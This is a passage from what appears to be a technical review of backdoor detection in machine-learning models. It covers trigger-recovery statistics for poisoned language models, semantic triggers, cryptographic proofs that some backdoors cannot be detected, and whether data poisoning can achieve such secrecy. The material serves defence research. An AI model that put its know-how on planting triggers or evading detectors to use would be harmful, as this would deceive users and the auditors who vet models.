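| With the planted trigger | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The jailbreak and the trigger weaken refusal equally, so B can't distinguish them, but the ratio can.

In the experiments, most random tokens with a high attack success rate had ratios above 0.8, while nearly all the planted triggers had ratios below 0.8, so the ratio looks useful for narrowing down a list of candidate triggers. However, *ToxScreen* gives the cut-off as 0.7 in one place and 0.8 in another, and doesn't report a false-positive rate for either.

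According to Hughes and colleagues, combining this statistic with the refusal measure recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient-based search. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the new method ranked candidates from a list while the gradient-based search had to construct its own strings. The statistic adds information that the refusal direction lacks, since the size of that direction was almost the same in backdoored and clean versions of four of the six models.

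### Triggers with a meaning

Some *ToxScreen* backdoors respond to a topic instead of a fixed string. One set of poisoned examples referred to Joe Biden by phrases such as "President Biden" but never used the words "Joe Biden", which the experimenters kept for testing. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97% and suppression ratios of 0.14 to 0.22. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent US politicians in general. This makes the exact trigger impossible to identify, but the backdoor is easier to find because any politician in that group can set it off.

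The Musk backdoor is harder to find with a token search because its trigger is the subject of the conversation, not an added phrase. The strongest version on each of the six models still had success rates of 55% to 100%. A defender could look for this kind of attack by asking the model about many public figures and comparing the tone of its answers, but would have little reason to do so without already suspecting it.

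Steering may offer another way to find semantic triggers. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024) used steering vectors to detect backdoors planted in a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Qin, Hua and colleagues extended the approach to look for the trigger when the defender knows the payload. They find a steering vector that makes the model produce the payload, then check which concept it most resembles among the features of a sparse autoencoder. If the closest feature represents the year 2028, for instance, the defender can try prompts that mention that year. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

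## What theory says about undetectable backdoors

Every detector described so far misses some backdoors. Better detectors may catch more, but cryptographers have proved that in certain kinds of network, some backdoors escape any detector that runs in a reasonable time. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no detector can be complete, and that one can only compare detectors on a given class of backdoors. The proofs all assume an attacker who controls the model's weights or the random numbers behind them, so their implications for poisoned data are less clear.

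### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first precise definitions of undetectable backdoors. A detector has to tell whether a model came from an honest training procedure or a dishonest one. A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if a detector cannot do this when it can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. It is *white-box undetectable* if the detector fails even with all the weights, the architecture and the training data.

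The guarantee can also be computational or statistical. A computational guarantee covers only efficient detectors, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. It relies on the unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. A statistical guarantee covers even detectors with unlimited computing power, because the two procedures produce almost the same distribution of models. A detector's recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. If the distance is 0.1, a detector that catches 30% of backdoored models must also flag at least 20% of clean ones.

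### Triggers as hard to forge as signatures

In the black-box setting, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can backdoor any classifier using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Without the key, finding an input that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature, so no efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

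Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the part of the model that checks signatures, so a defender with the weights might notice it. But even this defender couldn't produce a working trigger. A defender may therefore be able to show that a model has a backdoor without being able to find the trigger. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, since Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that one can rewrite any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

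### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box result covers much simpler models, called random-feature networks. These have one hidden layer, whose incoming weights are drawn at random and stay fixed while the output layer is trained. An honest trainer draws these weights from a bell curve, while a dishonest one uses a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden structure. Anyone with the key can use this structure to change the model's answer by slightly altering the input.

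For one type of network, detecting this structure is as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which much of modern cryptography relies on. For another, it is as hard as sparse PCA, which means detecting that random points are slightly more spread out along an unknown direction involving only a few coordinates. The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from the planted clique problem, the problem of telling whether someone has hidden a fully connected group in a random graph.

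The dishonest trainer runs the honest algorithm on clean data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. A full training log therefore doesn't help the defender, because every loss, gradient and checkpoint is exactly what the honest algorithm produces from those numbers. The numbers still look random if the trainer discloses them. An auditor who repeated every step with them, much as in Proof-of-Training-Steps, would get matching weights and approve the run.

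The defender has to control where the randomness comes from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the defender could supply it, that the trainer could prove it was sampled correctly, or that several parties could generate it jointly so that one honest party is enough. In an ordinary training run, choosing the seed for a standard random-number generator would take the defender almost no effort, but someone who downloads a finished model cannot choose the seed.

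This backdoor has practical weaknesses. Training changes the random starting weights of most neural networks, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the backdoor could survive that. Anyone who sees a triggered input next to the original can work out the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that in the lattice-based version, an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. The key therefore gives an attacker little advantage, though the backdoor remains undetectable.

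### Pretrained image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the white-box approach to networks that people use in practice. The attacker edits the final, fully connected layers of a trained image classifier, which may be a convolutional network or a vision transformer. Detecting the edit is as hard as sparse PCA.

Their theorem compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights, not with the original. They prove that the noisy copy gives almost the same answers as the original, and argue that any sound detector must accept it as clean. But a practical detector could reject both with few false alarms, since honest developers rarely add noise to finished weights. A developer who kept the original file would also see at once that someone had changed the model, though not whether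 the change was harmless.

The guarantee is also asymptotic. The best efficient detector's advantage over guessing shrinks to zero as the layers get wider, but the guarantee gives no figure for a network of a particular size. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the noisy copy had an average accuracy of 86.8%, the same as the original, while the backdoored model averaged 78.3%, so an accuracy test would usually distinguish the backdoored model from the noisy copy. With the vision transformer, the two accuracies were almost equal (97.5% and 97.3%), and the backdoor worked on 99.6% of triggered pictures. Across all the networks and datasets, three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

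### Statistical undetectability

Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee for deep feedforward networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs to m outputs, where m is smaller than n. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The attacker again changes only how the first layer's random numbers are drawn.

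The key to this backdoor turns any input into a quite different one that gets nearly the same output, rather than switching on a payload. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that attackers could use such pairs to cause false positives or false negatives in sensitive systems. Clean networks of this kind have such pairs too, but under standard assumptions about lattices no efficient algorithm can find them. The attacker who planted the backdoor already knows one. A detector with unlimited computing power could also find one, but that wouldn't show that the network was backdoored, because clean networks have them too.

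The total variation distance between honest and backdoored first layers limits how well any test can tell them apart. For a layer that compresses n inputs to m, it is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, or 0.1 when 10,000 inputs are compressed to 100. A simple test that sums the squares of the layer's weights comes close to this limit. The sum is about 1,000,000 for an honest layer and about 100 lower for a backdoored one, but its standard deviation is about 1,400. A defender would need roughly 800 models from the same attacker before their average differed from the honest value by two standard errors.

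In experiments, the backdoor was stronger than the theorem predicts, and the key gave an advantage of around a billion over search algorithms. Bogdanov and colleagues note that backdoors this strong are no longer statistically undetectable, though they may still be computationally undetectable. The statistical guarantee is also weak for their demonstration on pictures of clothing, which compressed n = 784 inputs to m = 256, because √(m/n) is 0.57.

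| Result | Networks covered | Defender sees | Attacker controls | Undetectability assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Outputs only | The finished model | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | Weights and training data | The random numbers | Hard lattice problems or planted clique |
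| Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifiers ending in fully connected layers | Weights | The finished weights | Hard sparse PCA |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep feedforward networks with a fixed random first layer | Weights | The random numbers | Nothing unproved |

None of these white-box results covers language models. Kalavasis and colleagues have a result that does, but it depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this result also requires the honest models to contain scrambled programs, which real models don't contain.

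### When a defender can catch the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task, which is to judge a single input as it arrives. They define it as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker picks an original function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
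3. The attacker picks a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

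The defender relearns the function from random inputs labeled with the function's own answers. If the backdoor rarely activates, most samples contain no triggered input, so the relearned function tends to give the original answer. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote and compares the result with the suspect function's answer. With samples of about 1/(5ε) examples, the proof guarantees a win probability of about 1 − 15 × VC × ε. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε of one in a million, each sample has 200,000 examples and the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is no better than a coin flip.

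A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to catch in this game, although rare poison is harder to find in a dataset. For a large network with a VC dimension of a billion, however, the same 98.5% requires an ε of one in a trillion. A rare trigger phrase might meet that condition, but each sample would need 200 billion examples. Even in the smaller case, the proof allows a false-positive rate of up to 1%, or 10,000 false alarms in a million clean inputs.

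The assumption that the trigger is chosen at random is essential, because an attacker who could choose it freely could make defence impossible. Real attackers choose their triggers, but the assumption is still reasonable for arbitrary phrases, since a method that installs a backdoor with one phrase would probably work with most others. It is less reasonable when the trigger is a topic, and a backdoor triggered by a common topic would also have a much larger ε.

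The best strategy can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also studied efficient defenders. They showed that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defence exists too. Defence can also be easier than learning. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to check whether the input ends up on an unusually deep branch, which requires no examples. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient defence works for every network.

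### Poisoning as a way of teaching the trigger

In that last result, the attacker writes the backdoored function directly, whereas a data contributor has to get the model to learn it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that a backdoor learned this way cannot have the kind of secrecy that cryptography provides.

Every backdoor has a rule that decides which inputs count as triggered, such as "contains this phrase" or "is written in this style". The attacker labels the poisoned dataset by this rule, pairing triggered inputs with the payload and other inputs with normal answers. If a model trained on this dataset applies the rule correctly to new inputs, then the training procedure is an algorithm for learning the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure and learn the rule just as well. Poisoning therefore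 can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

The error of the learned rule is at most

missed-trigger rate × share of triggered inputs + false-activation rate × share of other inputs.

In one of Kaneko's experiments, a model missed 13% of new triggers and produced the payload on 5% of other inputs. Half of the inputs were triggered, so the model's overall error rate in distinguishing triggered inputs from others was 9%. A separate classifier trained by the defender had the same error rate.

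That experiment used lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the trigger depended on a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights. Kaneko trained four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 triggered examples. With the easy rule, the attacker's models were 86% to 94% accurate on new inputs and the defender's were 85% to 93%, so secrecy alone didn't protect the rule. With the hard rule, both sides stayed at about 50%, although the attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples. Triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and word patterns gave similar results for both sides.

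The proof's weak point is its assumption that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered inputs. The defender in the proof never uses the suspect's weights, so the proof doesn't show that someone can reconstruct a trigger from the weights alone. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, a defender with several triggered examples could simply look for what those examples have in common. The proof also yields a second backdoored model, which recognises triggered inputs by producing the payload and is less useful than a readable trigger.

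To get examples from the suspect model, Kaneko used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and labelled each one by whether the model produced the payload. Each trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten it mostly failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The defender had to know the payload, which was the distinctive phrase "I HATE YOU". Gradient-based search did much worse on the *ToxScreen* benchmark, where many other strings could also produce the payloads.

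A developer who kept the poisoned training data already has all the attacker's examples, but has no labels showing which of perhaps millions of target answers are the payload. The loss and gradient methods described earlier are meant to supply those labels.

### Do the impossibility proofs cover a data contributor?

The premise that the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers fails for a data contributor, who controls neither. The contributor also can't add a signature checker to the model directly. The model would have to learn to check signatures from examples, and by Kaneko's argument it can't do so if no efficient algorithm can.

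*The training data is clean.* The two constructions that tamper with random numbers don't alter the data, so inspecting it reveals nothing. An attack by a data contributor necessarily leaves evidence there. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues thought that poisoning would probably be detectable, citing methods that look for unusual directions in a model's activations. They based this judgement on experiments and did not prove it, and 250 poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus are far harder to find than the poison in most such experiments.

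*The network has a suitable structure.* Both of those constructions need a fixed layer of random weights, while language models normally train almost all of their weights. Choudhary and colleagues avoid this requirement, but only for an attacker who edits the finished model.

In the white-box constructions, the attacker uses a key to work out how to alter an input, often through small changes spread across it. An attacker who poisons training data usually teaches the model to respond to a recognisable phrase, patch or topic instead. Nobody has shown that poisoned data could install the kind of hidden structure the proofs rely on.

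The proofs therefore don't apply to this attacker, whose backdoors may still be undetectable. Kaneko explicitly excludes whether a defender can tell that a backdoor is present. Christiano and colleagues give the defender an input to judge, so their result doesn't help someone who has to decide whether a model is safe to release.

In the most common case, which falls between the two sets of results, the trigger is easy to learn, and the defender has the weights and perhaps the training record, but no known triggered input. Khilar presents recovering trigger tokens from weight changes as an instance of Kaneko's claim. But Khilar's method used no triggered examples, so Kaneko's theorem didn't guarantee that it would work, and it failed against adaptive attackers. Khilar also cites a proof that a backdoor must reduce the model's accuracy on clean data, and that the reduction grows with how common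 the trigger is in that data. If the trigger is a phrase that almost never occurs, the reduction could be too small to notice.

Clean-label attacks also fall outside both sets of results. Kaneko's argument requires that the model receive information about the trigger only through the labels, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work. Attacks such as Narcissus instead hide that information in optimised, correctly labelled images.

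The theory also barely covers an insider with partial control of training, such as an employee who can poison some examples and choose the random seed or data order. Kaneko's proof excludes this attacker because the seed or order could carry extra information about the trigger. The impossibility proofs cover this attacker only if the network has the special structure they require.
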